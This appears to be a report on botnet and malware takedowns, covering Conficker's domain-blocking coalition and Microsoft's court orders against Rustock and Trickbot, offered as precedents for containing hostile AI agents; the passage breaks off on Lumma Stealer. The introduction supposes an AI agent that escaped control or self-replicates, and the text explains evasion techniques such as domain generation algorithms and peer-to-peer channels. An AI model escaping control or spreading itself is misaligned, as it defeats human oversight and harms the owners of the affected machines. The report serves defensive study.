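# Botnet and malware takedowns as precedents for containing hostile AI agents

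## What is a botnet, and what does a takedown involve?

A botnet is a network of computers controlled remotely by someone who does not own them. Each computer, or bot, runs malicious software (malware) that fetches instructions over the internet and carries them out, often without the owner noticing. Servers, home routers, phones, security cameras and television boxes can become bots. The person or group in control is called the operator or, in much of the research literature, the "botmaster". The first bots, in 1993, were harmless helper programs on Internet Relay Chat, an early chat system. The first botnet to attract public attention appeared in 2000 and sent more than 1.25 million malicious emails within a year, according to *Botnet business models, takedown attempts, and the darkweb market* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023). Botnets have since grown much larger, and Dutch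 police disrupted one of 17 million computers, phones and tablets, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Police Dismantle Massive 17-Million-Device Botnet*.

A takedown is a coordinated operation to deprive operators of their botnet or malware service. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) calls it a "months-to-years long process" and lists the usual steps: identify the victims, identify the infected machines, analyse the malware, repair the machines, and seize the domain names through which the operator reaches them. These steps serve two aims, containment and remediation. Containment stops a threat from spreading or receiving orders, and it can succeed completely even if none of the infected machines are repaired. Remediation removes the malware from those machines and fixes the vulnerability that let it in.

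Takedowns have become a point of comparison for a newer concern, the hostile autonomous agent. This is an AI system that pursues harmful goals over many steps without human direction, whether a person launched it or it escaped control. Unlike a bot, which follows its operator's commands, such an agent would decide its own next step. Researchers have already run experiments with agents that spread themselves. In both cases, defenders must deal with software on machines that belong to other people in many countries, where no single company, court or police force has authority over all of them. Coalitions have been trying to act under those conditions since 2008, and many of their actions and the results are on record.

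### How a computer becomes a bot

Malware reaches a machine either by itself or with a person's unwitting help. A worm spreads by itself. Each infected machine scans the network for others with a weakness it can use and copies the worm to them. Other malware needs someone to open an attachment, plug in an infected drive or visit a malicious web page. Gootloader, malware that police in several countries acted against in November 2026, spread through search engines. Its operators infected sites built on the WordPress publishing software and so pushed untrustworthy pages high into the search results, where people clicked on them, according to the Dutch police (Politie) statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

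Infection often happens in stages. *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014) traces one chain from the British police's point of view. The Cutwail botnet sent spam that delivered a small program called Upatre. Upatre installed Gameover Zeus, which stole banking credentials and sometimes installed Cryptolocker, which locked the victim's files for ransom. Upatre is a loader, malware designed to install other malware, often for paying customers. Because of loaders, botnet operators can pay for installations or buy bots in bundles instead of infecting machines themselves.

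Some devices ship with malware already installed, including the more than 1.3 million Android television boxes in XCPE, a botnet that Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*).

### How bots find their instructions

An infected machine is of little use to the operator until it makes contact. In the simplest design, the malware contains the numeric internet address of a command-and-control server, which the machine contacts for instructions and updates. Grum, which sent about a quarter of the world's spam in 2010, worked this way, and the fixed addresses helped researchers at the security company FireEye locate its servers.

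The domain name system (DNS) translates a readable name into a numeric address, so an operator who loses one server can point the name at another. Defenders can still target a fixed name, so some malware contains a domain generation algorithm, code that lets bots compute each day's list of web domains at which to look for instructions. The operator runs the same code, registers one name from the list and waits for the bots to try it. According to Addis and Garrick, Cryptolocker's algorithm produced 1,000 possible names a day under seven endings, including .com and .ru. Conficker, a worm of 2008, used the same technique. Defenders must block every name on the list because the operator needs only one that works, but anyone who has extracted the algorithm can compute the next day's list in advance.

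A peer-to-peer botnet has no central servers. Its machines pass instructions to one another, so the operator can send a command to any of them and it spreads to the rest. This design is harder to build than one with a central server and much harder to shut down. Georgoulias and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which several servers each handle a group of bots that communicate as peers, and botnets with servers inside the anonymity network Tor, where only someone with the exact address can find them.

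### How operators earn money

An operator can use the bots directly or sell access to them. Operators who use the bots themselves can steal from bank accounts, lock files and demand a ransom, threaten to flood a website with traffic unless its owner pays, or mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Sellers behave much like ordinary online traders. They advertise on hidden marketplaces, rent out botnets by subscription, charge per installation or per click, provide technical support and look after their ratings.

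Botnet operators also sell residential proxy services, which were prominent in the takedowns of 2026. Customers pay to route their traffic through somebody's home connection, which hides where the traffic comes from. The XCPE boxes earned money this way and through advertising fraud, and Google found that their Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, also sold criminals access to the boxes for their own malware. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that security firms had linked to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. According to *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026), NetNut's customers mostly used the connections to scrape websites, commit advertising fraud and take over accounts.

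### The levers of a takedown

Georgoulias and colleagues tabulated 28 notable takedown attempts from 2008 to 2021. Eighteen redirected domains, seventeen seized or shut down servers, four interfered with a peer-to-peer network, and one, against the Mirai botnet, used data left behind by the operator's anonymous profiles. Ten combined two or more of these methods. Among the early cases, police took part in the actions against Mariposa, Bredolab and Coreflood, while those against Waledac, Rustock, Kelihos and Zeus went through civil courts, according to *With great power comes great responsibility*. In the remaining early cases, private firms relied on technical means and the goodwill of the control servers' owners.

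A takedown starts with researchers at security companies and universities taking a copy of the malware apart (reverse engineering) to learn which servers it contacts, how it generates domains and how its peers find each other. Anyone with the skill can do this, and police bring in outside experts to help. During the action against Gameover Zeus, specialists from four outside organisations were in the operations rooms or on standby. Analysis alone does not harm the operator, and its findings can go out of date when a new version of the malware uses new addresses or a new algorithm.

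Registries and registrars control domain names. Registries run whole endings such as .com, and registrars are companies that sell individual names. Courts can compel both, and some cooperate without an order. *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), a paper from ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system, sets out what an order should specify. The registry can disable a name, or point it at a notice or at a server that the authorities operate. This is harder when the registries are in different countries. Cryptolocker used names under seven endings, run by six registries in three countries. American court orders compelled four of the registries, the British one marked the names for manual review, and the Russian one blocked them.

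Seizing a domain doesn't stop bots that connect through IP addresses or peers, and criminals can regain control of the domain. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019) identified more than 620,000 seized domains. Of those seized in the most recent ten months, more than 14% were already back on the market, and criminals had bought some released domains again. After his domains were seized, the operator of Mariposa, a 2009 botnet, bribed an employee of the registrar and regained control of his bots.

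A botnet's servers are in data centres, where the hosting firm can disconnect them. Some firms do so when shown evidence; otherwise police need a warrant, and if the servers are in several countries, they have to work with several legal systems. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, reports in *Joint operation by police and NCSC takes down major botnet* that in the Dutch case of 17 million devices, police seized several servers for their investigation and the hosting provider itself took the botnet offline. Operators protect themselves with spare servers and with "bulletproof" hosts, which tolerate criminal customers. The bots remain intact when a server is lost and keep trying to reconnect.

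Defenders can redirect those attempts to a server they run, called a sinkhole. To redirect a domain, the registry or registrar changes its nameserver record, so that bots looking up the domain get the defenders' address. A peer-to-peer botnet has no such record, so defenders plant false entries in the bots' lists of peers. The FBI, Microsoft, some registrars and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation all run sinkholes. For the Necurs botnet, which had millions of potential domains, Shadowserver supplied its own registrar, the Registrar of Last Resort (Shadowserver, 2020).

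A sinkhole cuts off commands and also records the infected machines' internet addresses, so that someone can warn the owners. This creates legal complications if the malware steals passwords, because the stolen data may now arrive at the sinkhole. The malware also stays on the machines, so the redirection has to hold for years. Alowaisheq and colleagues took over a domain that the FBI had seized, because the bureau had left an outdated nameserver record in place.

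Owners of infected machines mostly have to remove the malware themselves, using tools from antivirus companies and updates from the makers of the vulnerable software. Occasionally the authorities do it for them. In April 2011 the FBI replaced the Coreflood botnet's servers with its own and sent out instructions that disabled the malware, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). In November 2026 US authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*. Accessing other people's computers raises legal and ethical questions, even when the purpose is to remove malware. If the original weakness isn't fixed, a cleaned machine can be infected again, and the operator still has the code.

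Arrests require police, prosecutors and a suspect within their reach. Mariposa's operator revealed his location by connecting to his server once without the software that hid it, and Spanish police arrested him. American grand juries indicted Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged administrator of Gameover Zeus, but his last known home was in Russia. An arrest does not disinfect any machines, and partners or customers who have the malware can keep using it.

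Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can also freeze botnet operators' money when police or a court require them to. In June 2026, during an operation against StealC, a password-stealing program, and other malware, investigators restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Freezing funds does not disable the servers, the code or the bots, but Georgoulias and colleagues think defenders have neglected the business side of botnets. They argue that pressure on the marketplaces and on sellers' reputations would target the reason botnets exist, and would avoid much of the reverse engineering and legal difficulty. Their argument is plausible but has hardly been tested, since Mirai was the only one of their 28 cases that touched the business side.

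### Speed, completeness and durability

These operations differ widely, but they can be compared on three measures. Speed is the time from a threat's first appearance to the action against it. The FBI seized NetNut's domains about two weeks after security firms published their findings on Popa, but the botnet was older than the publication, so counting from publication makes the response look faster than it was. *Botnet Takedown Initiatives* (Shirazi, 2015) measures from discovery. First appearance is a stricter starting point, and it covers the whole period in which the threat could do damage. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, ran for 23 years before a takedown in 2026, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026).

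The completeness of a takedown depends on the share of control channels that defenders cut and the share of infected machines that they clean. If defenders miss even a few channels, the operators can regain control. In 2008 defenders shut down the servers of Srizbi, a spam botnet, and registered names from its domain generation algorithm in advance, but the operators regained control through the same algorithm. The share of machines cleaned is difficult to measure because a sinkhole counts internet addresses, and one machine may use many of them over the years. Investigators have linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality, which at its peak comprised up to one million infected machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

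Durability is the time until a threat regroups, meaning that it returns under the same name or as a recognisable successor. In November 2026, five months after the June operation against StealC, European police took down more than 100 servers in its rebuilt network. StealC therefore regrouped in less than five months, since the new network must have been running for some time before the police reached it. Durability also matters because, as Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Marked for Disruption*, operators who escape prosecution or keep part of their botnet may rebuild it in a more resilient form, which makes the next takedown harder.

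## How was Conficker contained?

The campaign against Conficker reused a method that had just failed against Srizbi, which was to register a botnet's future domain names before its operators could. Srizbi was a botnet of Windows machines that sent billions of spam emails a day, and in November 2008 internet providers cut off the servers that controlled it. Bots that lost their servers checked for instructions at four generated domain names, which changed every 72 hours, according to Krebs's *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (2009). FireEye worked out the names and registered them first. It paid the fees itself, and the block held for about two weeks until the money ran out, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). On 25 November, the day after FireEye stopped, somebody else registered the new names and Srizbi was sending spam again.

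Conficker, a worm that also infected Windows machines, was then four days old. Its bots looked for instructions at 250 generated domain names a day, while Srizbi's went through four every three days. A coalition called the Conficker Working Group still blocked nearly all of Conficker's names. The Rendon Group, a consultancy, wrote an account of the coalition's work for the US Department of Homeland Security, based on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. The other main source, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), is a chronology by a member of ICANN's security staff. Both accounts rely heavily on people describing their own work, so they are better evidence for what the coalition did than for how well it went.

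### The outbreak

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let an attacker run code on a Windows machine over the network, without a password or any action by the user. The company released it ahead of the next monthly update because attack code was already circulating. Chinese hackers were reportedly the first to sell this code as a package, for $37.80, according to *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009).

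Conficker appeared on 21 November, 29 days after the patch. SRI International, the Californian research institute where Porras and his colleagues worked, was monitoring a set of internet addresses for break-in attempts. For most of 20 November it recorded about 3,000 an hour, little more than older malware usually produced. The number began to climb at six in the evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

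The patch protected anyone who had installed it, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009. People with counterfeit copies of Windows were especially unlikely to update. By late December 2008, SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers were infected. Version B, which appeared on 29 December, could also guess weak passwords and spread on USB drives, so it reached machines that the first version could not have, including some inside the US government.

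### Predicting and buying the names

Porras and colleagues reverse-engineered versions A and B and described how the bots found their instructions. Each bot fed the current date into a random number generator to produce 250 strings of letters, then added an ending such as .com or .info to each to form a domain name. Every bot used the same date, so they all produced the same list. Version A went through its list every three hours, and version B every two. The SRI team could see a future day's names by moving the clock forward on a machine they had deliberately infected.

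Owning a domain name let the defenders keep it from Conficker's author and count the infected machines that contacted it, but it did not let them control the bots. Each bot checked for the author's digital signature and discarded any file that lacked it. As a result, rival criminals could not use the domains to hijack the botnet, and defenders could not send a removal command like the one the FBI later sent to Coreflood.

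At first they did this one by one and with their own money. Krebs reports that the SRI team found hundreds of the domains already registered, many of them by researchers and antivirus companies who wanted to measure the worm. At least one researcher had registered some in the names of the FBI and Microsoft. The FBI was investigating people who had recently bought such domains. Version B's list did not overlap with version A's, so there were now 500 domains to buy every day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) says that buying them through ordinary registrars "quickly became unworkable". Much of the burden fell on Support Intelligence, a small San Francisco security firm that was paying for the registrations itself.

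On 28 January 2009, 68 days after the outbreak, a researcher at Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the fees, and Shadowserver set up a mailing list for the people working on Conficker. That day is the closest thing to a starting date for the coalition.

### The registries join

Any volunteer would have struggled to pay for the names, though the registries could set them aside without buying them. But under their contracts with ICANN, the operators of endings such as .com may not reserve names on their own initiative. On 3 February, registry operators, ICANN's management, researchers and an FBI representative met in Atlanta during a conference on the security of the domain name system. Three companies, Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, managed the five endings that version A used, so a handful of people could agree on most of what was needed. ICANN waived its fees and, according to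 Krebs, allowed registries to set aside any name that Conficker would try to contact.

From then on, researchers generated the lists and sent them to the registries, which blocked the names or pointed them at sinkholes. Version B also used .cn, and the coalition had worried about whether China would cooperate, but the Chinese registry agreed soon after a public holiday. According to some analysts, it took over names that were already registered, without first checking who owned them.

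Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, 83 days after the outbreak, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By that day the coalition had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a new variant, B++, which could accept updates without contacting a domain. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) said the coalition had "largely defanged" the domain route and described B++ as a greater threat than plain B because it could bypass that route.

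### Version C

The author responded more forcefully with version C, which researchers identified in late February and early March. From 1 April, it was to generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (116 by another count), most of them country domains. It also let infected machines find one another and share signed updates peer to peer. It had more aggressive defenses, closing security programs and blocking access to the websites of Microsoft and antivirus companies. SRI International thought the longer list of domains might be "a direct retort" to the coalition. Some members suspected it was a decoy, meant to exhaust them while the author relied on the peer-to-peer channel.

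The versions compare as follows, using the Working Group's letters. Microsoft used different ones, and its version D is the Working Group's C.

| Version | First seen | Names generated per day | Top-level domains | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Spread through the Windows flaw |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | USB drives and weak passwords |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250, same list as B | 8 | Updates without a domain |
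| C | Late February to 4 March 2009 | 50,000, of which each bot tried 500 | 110 or more | Peer-to-peer updates |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None | None | Delivered scareware and spam software to machines with C |

The coalition now had less than a month to enlist more than 100 registries. ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date or led to people without the authority to act. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) mentions the group's information "go packs" for internet providers. There was also one for registries, which explained the threat and what they should do. Most registries agreed to help, but one accused ICANN of threatening it, a few said that domestic rules did not allow them to register names in this way, and some would not act without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list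 of names changes daily, waiting even a day for an order can be too long.

The registries also had to check whether any names on the list already belonged to somebody. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of bots were due to contact it on 13 March. The airline redirected the address to one of the coalition's sinkholes. The coalition also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained.

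### The arithmetic of a missed domain

Bots running version A or B tried all 250 names on their daily list. If the defenders missed one and the author registered it, every bot that was online that day could find it. If the defenders had blocked each name with 99.9% reliability, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all 250 on a given day would have been 0.999^250, or about 78%. The author would therefore have had at least one name available to register on about 22% of days.

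A bot running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If each bot made its own random choice every day, one name that defenders missed would reach 1% of the bots. If they missed one name every day, those names would reach about 26% of the bots after 30 days (1 − 0.99^30) and half after 69.

The longer list made each missed name much less useful to the author, but it also made misses far more likely. If defenders blocked 99.9% of the names, 50 would still slip through every day, and an author who registered all of them would reach about 40% of the bots that day. A registry that refused to cooperate would do more damage. If the names were spread evenly over 110 top-level domains, each registry had about 455 a day to block. If one registry left its share open, an author willing to pay for them all could reach 99% of the bots in a day. These figures leave out the peer-to-peer channel, through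 which even the 1% of bots that found a single missed name could have passed an update to other machines.

The misses were in the short lists. On 10 and 17 March the coalition failed to register names that version B was due to contact, and Conficker's author used them to upgrade machines to version C. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another, and blames human error, including mistakes in generating the lists. On 19 March one member wrote to the group, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c".

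That was too gloomy. Nearly a million machines moved to version C, but many stayed behind. Porras and colleagues estimated that fewer than three million active machines had version B and fewer than one million had version A. The reason so many did not upgrade is uncertain, but the malware author's server may have lacked the capacity. Version A had also contacted one fixed address, TrafficConverter.biz, and on 24 November 2008 at least 179,000 internet addresses contacted that site more than 83 million times in 12 hours. KrebsOnSecurity quotes the researcher Joe Stewart as saying that a real file there would probably have brought the site down, because so many machines would have tried to download it at once. The missed names also cannot account for every upgrade, because some machines already had version C on 5 March, five days before the first miss.

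### What the coalition achieved

Journalists had treated 1 April as the day of a possible attack, though the coalition's material said that no major event was planned, and no attack came. The Rendon Group reports that all of that day's domain names had been blocked. This was remarkable for a system put together in a few weeks, and a little surprising because some registries had said they could not take part.

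A week later Conficker's author got around the block by sending version E to machines with version C through the peer-to-peer channel. Version E installed scareware, which shows false virus warnings and sells a useless cure, and Waledac, a spam program that Microsoft later took legal action against. Version E was set to delete itself on 3 May and leave version C behind. The Rendon Group knew of no later versions.

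Apart from the March misses, the coalition cut versions A and B off from their author almost completely. Those versions accounted for most of the infected machines. The coalition never cut off version C as thoroughly, but members thought it was more important to contain the older versions. When some country registries later stopped blocking version C's domain names, members considered the loss mostly symbolic.

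No estimate suggests that the coalition came close to cleaning up the infected machines. In October 2009, eleven months after the outbreak, Shadowserver estimated that about seven million systems still had version A, B or C. The true number is uncertain because sinkholes count IP addresses, not machines. Early in 2009, Porras and colleagues counted 4.7 million addresses for version A and 6.7 million for version B, but thought that fewer than four million machines were active in total. The Rendon Group, working from about six million addresses a year after the outbreak, estimated between five and thirteen million machines. Version C did decline, from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Researchers who followed the clean-up had six years of data. According to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019), as many as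 500,000 unpatched Windows machines may still have had the worm in 2019.

Coalition members called the effort to clean infected computers an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure", though one thought the goal was impossible from the start. Microsoft released a removal tool on 11 January 2009, but it did not reach people who never updated their computers. Cleaned machines caught the worm again from USB drives. The coalition had no authority to touch other people's computers, and Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led it, complained that laws against running programs without the owner's permission also prevented defenders from releasing a cure.

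The blocking had to continue for as long as machines stayed infected. Version C alone generated 13.75 million domain names over the 275 days from 1 April to the end of 2009. Registries had begun asking how long this would last, and nobody knew. Most of the country registries agreed to continue until the end of the year, some reluctantly. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, describes a core team that kept maintaining the list and running the sinkholes long after the public had lost interest.

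### Did the coalition stop the author?

All but one of the members interviewed for the Rendon Group's report thought the coalition had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. One said, "We made one guy's life really hard for a while." The timing of new versions is good evidence that the worm's author noticed the coalition's work. B++ appeared four days after the coalition's public launch, and version C multiplied the number of domain names by 200 just when the coalition had learned to block the shorter lists.

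But the author (possibly several people) stopped while he still had a working channel. Version E showed that he could send new software to machines with version C whatever the registries did, and there were several hundred thousand of them, enough for a large criminal business. The blocked domains can't explain why he left those machines alone after April. Some members conceded this, because they thought a determined author would have found and used an error in the lists. The Rendon Group remarks that this one did not seem to have tried his hardest.

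The journalist Mark Bowden offered an explanation for this in a 2019 article in *The New York Times*, which Bekker summarises. Bowden relied on a December 2015 paper in a restricted US government journal, which argued that Ukrainian criminals had built Conficker as a platform for theft and that it had grown far beyond what they wanted. With security experts all over the world watching, the botnet had become "too hot to use". If that is right, the coalition still contributed, because it drew much of the attention. But the attention would then have mattered more than the blocking, at least for version C. For versions A and B, the blocking mattered whatever Conficker's creators intended, because it was the main obstacle if they, or a buyer, later decided to use the botnet.

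No one has proven who wrote Conficker. Version A shut itself down on machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which suggested early on that its author wanted to avoid trouble with the Ukrainian police. In June 2011 Ukraine's security service announced raids on a gang that had made $72 million from scareware, and said the gang had used Conficker. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the FBI would confirm only that a Conficker variant appeared to have been one of the ways the scareware was delivered. The gang could have used Conficker this way whether it built the botnet or paid for access to it.

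US courts later convicted two people in the scareware case, both of whom the Justice Department describes as payment processors. The first, a Swede, received 48 months, according to the department's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*. Neither was convicted of writing Conficker, and no arrest has settled who did. Bowden writes that most experts now accept the Ukrainian explanation but that some still disagree. Some experts have connected Conficker with another candidate, Peter Levashov, the Russian who ran the Kelihos botnet, according to F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*. The criminal explanation seems the likeliest, given the scareware and the lack of public evidence of state involvement, but it depends heavily on a paper that few people have been able to read.

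### The group's own lessons

Most of the coalition's founders already knew each other from earlier work, and several thought it could act only because of this. Competitors shared data and registries accepted lists of domain names from people they trusted, without contracts. But relying on personal ties left some researchers out. SRI had published its analysis of versions A and B before anyone from the institute was a member, and another researcher said nobody had invited him. Then version C forced the group to admit strangers. By late March at least 300 people were on the main mailing list, and some members feared that the author was reading it. The group had already split in mid-March into smaller teams for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkholes and other tasks, with about a dozen people making the main decisions. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the split was necessary and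 largely successful. Some said it should have come sooner, and several complained that the teams did not always tell each other what they were doing.

The second lesson concerned the sinkhole data, which had commercial value. A security company could use a list of infected machines to sell its services to their owners, and a criminal could use it to find victims. In February the group moved the data to Georgia Tech, a university that most members regarded as neutral, and agreed on rules for access. China ran its own sinkhole, and sharing data with the United States caused friction. Several researchers also thought the group had made too little use of its data, particularly for tracing infected machines.

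Members also wanted a few paid staff. Most had other jobs and did this work at night and at weekends, with nobody to check the lists daily or hold anyone responsible for mistakes. The recommendations include hiring two or three employees, and no interviewee wanted more than five. Some believed such a team would have prevented the errors of March, while others thought errors would have happened anyway. The lack of staff was also a problem because the effort had no end date. Members most often said they would have advised themselves a year earlier to prepare for a longer campaign.

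In response to Conficker, ICANN began to look for a specific security contact at each country registry. It also created a procedure for the registries of general endings such as .com to get a quick waiver of their contracts in an emergency. Piscitello is doubtful about relying on blocklists again, because a malware author can add domains to the list much more easily than the registries can block them. He also warns against replacing volunteers entirely with formal structures, since some people and registries would not take part.

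Members disagreed about the US government. Several complained that agencies received information but shared none, and one described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government had funded SRI's research. Some wanted public money for shared tools and staff, but feared that a leading role for the US government would make it harder to work with other countries.

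The interviewers also asked several members whether they could have handled two threats of this size at once. One thought they would have found a way. Another saw "no chance". A third said they had already faced two at once, because criminals were spreading the Zeus banking malware at the same time: "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker."

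## What have Microsoft's court orders achieved?

The coalition against Conficker had to persuade each registry to help, and some would not act without a court order. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained such an order against Waledac, the spam program that Conficker had installed the year before. A federal court in Virginia ordered the registry to disable 277 domain names before Waledac's operators knew about the lawsuit. Over the next ten years Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of investigators and lawyers, took part in 23 operations against malware and state-backed hackers.

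Microsoft's court orders have quickly taken domains and servers away from operators, but their effects have been much less consistent. Of the four botnets and malware services compared here, only Rustock disappeared without returning or leaving a recognisable successor.

### How a company obtains an order

Investigators first have to find the domains and internet addresses that control the botnet. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) describes this work for Trickbot, malware that began by stealing banking passwords and later delivered ransomware. The company analysed about 61,000 Trickbot samples and watched infected computers connect to their control servers. The list of domains and addresses should be nearly complete before anyone goes to court.

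The company then files a lawsuit, which it can do only if it has been harmed itself. Microsoft argues that the malware injures its customers and misuses its software and its name. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) lists the claims Microsoft has used. These include violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property. Microsoft has also claimed conversion (treating another's property as one's own), unjust enrichment, negligence and trademark infringement. In the Trickbot case it added copyright for the first time, hoping to use the same claim abroad, because more countries have copyright laws than laws on computer crime. Federal prosecutors had fewer grounds to choose from in 2021, when they could seek an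 injunction against a botnet only if it engaged in fraud or illegal wiretapping.

Microsoft usually sues "John Does", defendants it cannot yet name. It requests a temporary restraining order under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It also asks the judge to decide without hearing the defendants (ex parte) and to keep the case secret, because operators who were warned could move their servers before the hearing. The judge considers whether Microsoft is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, whether that harm outweighs the harm to the defendants, and whether the order serves the public interest. Microsoft also posts a bond to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains.

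Microsoft's court orders bind the firms that host the servers, because anonymous operators abroad can ignore an American judge. The Trickbot order required data centres and hosting providers in six US states to block traffic to the listed addresses and disable the servers. It also let Microsoft send them further addresses if the operators moved. When an order covers domains, the registry redirects them to Microsoft's sinkholes. In the Trickbot case, Microsoft sometimes needed less than three hours to find a new server, identify its host, choose the legal route and get the server disabled. One provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

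A restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it, so Microsoft soon returns for a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues. By then the court has usually lifted the secrecy, and Microsoft must try to tell the defendants about the lawsuit. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023), in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, describe months of subpoenas to find the operators' email and messaging accounts, followed by repeated notices, in the operators' own language where Microsoft knows it. Hogan-Burney led the Digital Crimes Unit, and Ramsey is a lawyer who specialises in these cases. If nobody appears in court, the judge can enter a default judgment, which makes the relief permanent.

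The order itself reaches only infrastructure under US jurisdiction. Elsewhere the company depends on foreign governments, police or the goodwill of providers.

### Waledac and Rustock

Microsoft estimated that Waledac could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. It also had a peer-to-peer channel, which researchers disrupted while the registry disabled the domains. Waledac did not recover, and later in 2010 the court permanently transferred the domains to Microsoft. But the operator was still free and still had his program, and by the end of that year a new spam botnet called Kelihos had appeared, with code so similar that some researchers called it Waledac 2.0.

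Rustock was much larger, with about a million infected computers that could send up to 30 billion spam emails a day. Its bots contacted their servers at fixed numeric addresses, and many of those servers were in American data centres. In March 2011 the court authorised US marshals to enter the buildings and seize the machines, and the order stayed secret until the raids were over, according to iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets*. The raids covered hosting facilities in seven cities. Dutch police helped with servers outside the United States, and China's computer emergency team blocked domain names that the bots could have fallen back on.

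Rustock never came back, and twelve years later it was still the only case that Hogan-Burney and Ramsey named as a "permanent disabling of infrastructure". Cleaning the infected computers took longer than containing the botnet, as it had with Conficker. Microsoft's sinkholes recorded about 1.6 million IP addresses in late March 2011 and still recorded about 700,000 in mid-June.

### Trickbot

Microsoft announced its action against Trickbot on 12 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election. Trickbot had infected more than a million devices since late 2016, and officials feared that criminals would use it to lock voter rolls or the systems that report results. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that the US military's Cyber Command was attacking the botnet separately. On 22 September and 1 October, Trickbot's control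 servers had sent out false settings that directed each bot to look for its control server on the infected computer itself. The botnet probably lost several thousand machines the first time, but its operators restored service within hours both times.

Intel 471's *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) found little effect on the first day of Microsoft's action. The security firm was running imitation bots that requested instructions from Trickbot. On 12 October, Trickbot's operators were giving their bots 50 server addresses, of which 19 worked. Only four of the 18 addresses listed in Microsoft's court filing were among those 50.

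Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports much better results the following week. The company had identified 69 core servers around the world and disabled 62. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off the owners' connections. The operators tried to add 59 new servers. Microsoft and its partners went back to court for further orders and disabled 58 of the new servers. By 18 October they had removed 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

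That percentage covers only the servers Microsoft knew about on one day. Within a week, the operators had found nearly as many replacements as they had servers at the start, so the defenders had to remove eight or more a day to keep up. Microsoft warned against "potentially misleading simplified snapshots". Its stated aim was only to disrupt Trickbot until election day on 3 November. Microsoft said the operators were spending their time on new servers instead of new attacks and had turned to a rival group to deliver their malware. If so, the action did much of what Microsoft wanted, although the company was judging its own work.

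The takedown's effect on Trickbot did not last. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point ranked Trickbot the most prevalent malware family in May, June and September 2021. They counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries after the takedown. In November 2021 they saw Trickbot's machines helping another botnet, Emotet, return. They concluded that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down.

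Defenders could seize much of Rustock's control system in a single day because it was in the United States, and they also blocked its fallback domains. Trickbot's servers, by contrast, were scattered across many countries. Its bots could also connect through Tor, and if every known server disappeared, they could look up a name in EmerDNS, a decentralised naming system with no registry that a court could send an order to. The operators would only have to set up a new server and point the name at it. Several groups were also spreading Trickbot, mostly by spam, so new infections could replace the bots it lost.

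Intel 471 predicted that only successful police action would stop Trickbot. No one arrested Rustock's operators either, yet they did not start again, and the reason is unknown. The seizure took away their bots, but its success may have lasted partly because a few criminals decided that rebuilding was not worth it.

### Lumma Stealer

Lumma Stealer is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to its user. Its operators rent it out, so they depend on customers to spread it. The main developer, a Russian known as Shamel, offered access from $250 and the source code for $20,000. In November 2023 he claimed about 400 active clients.

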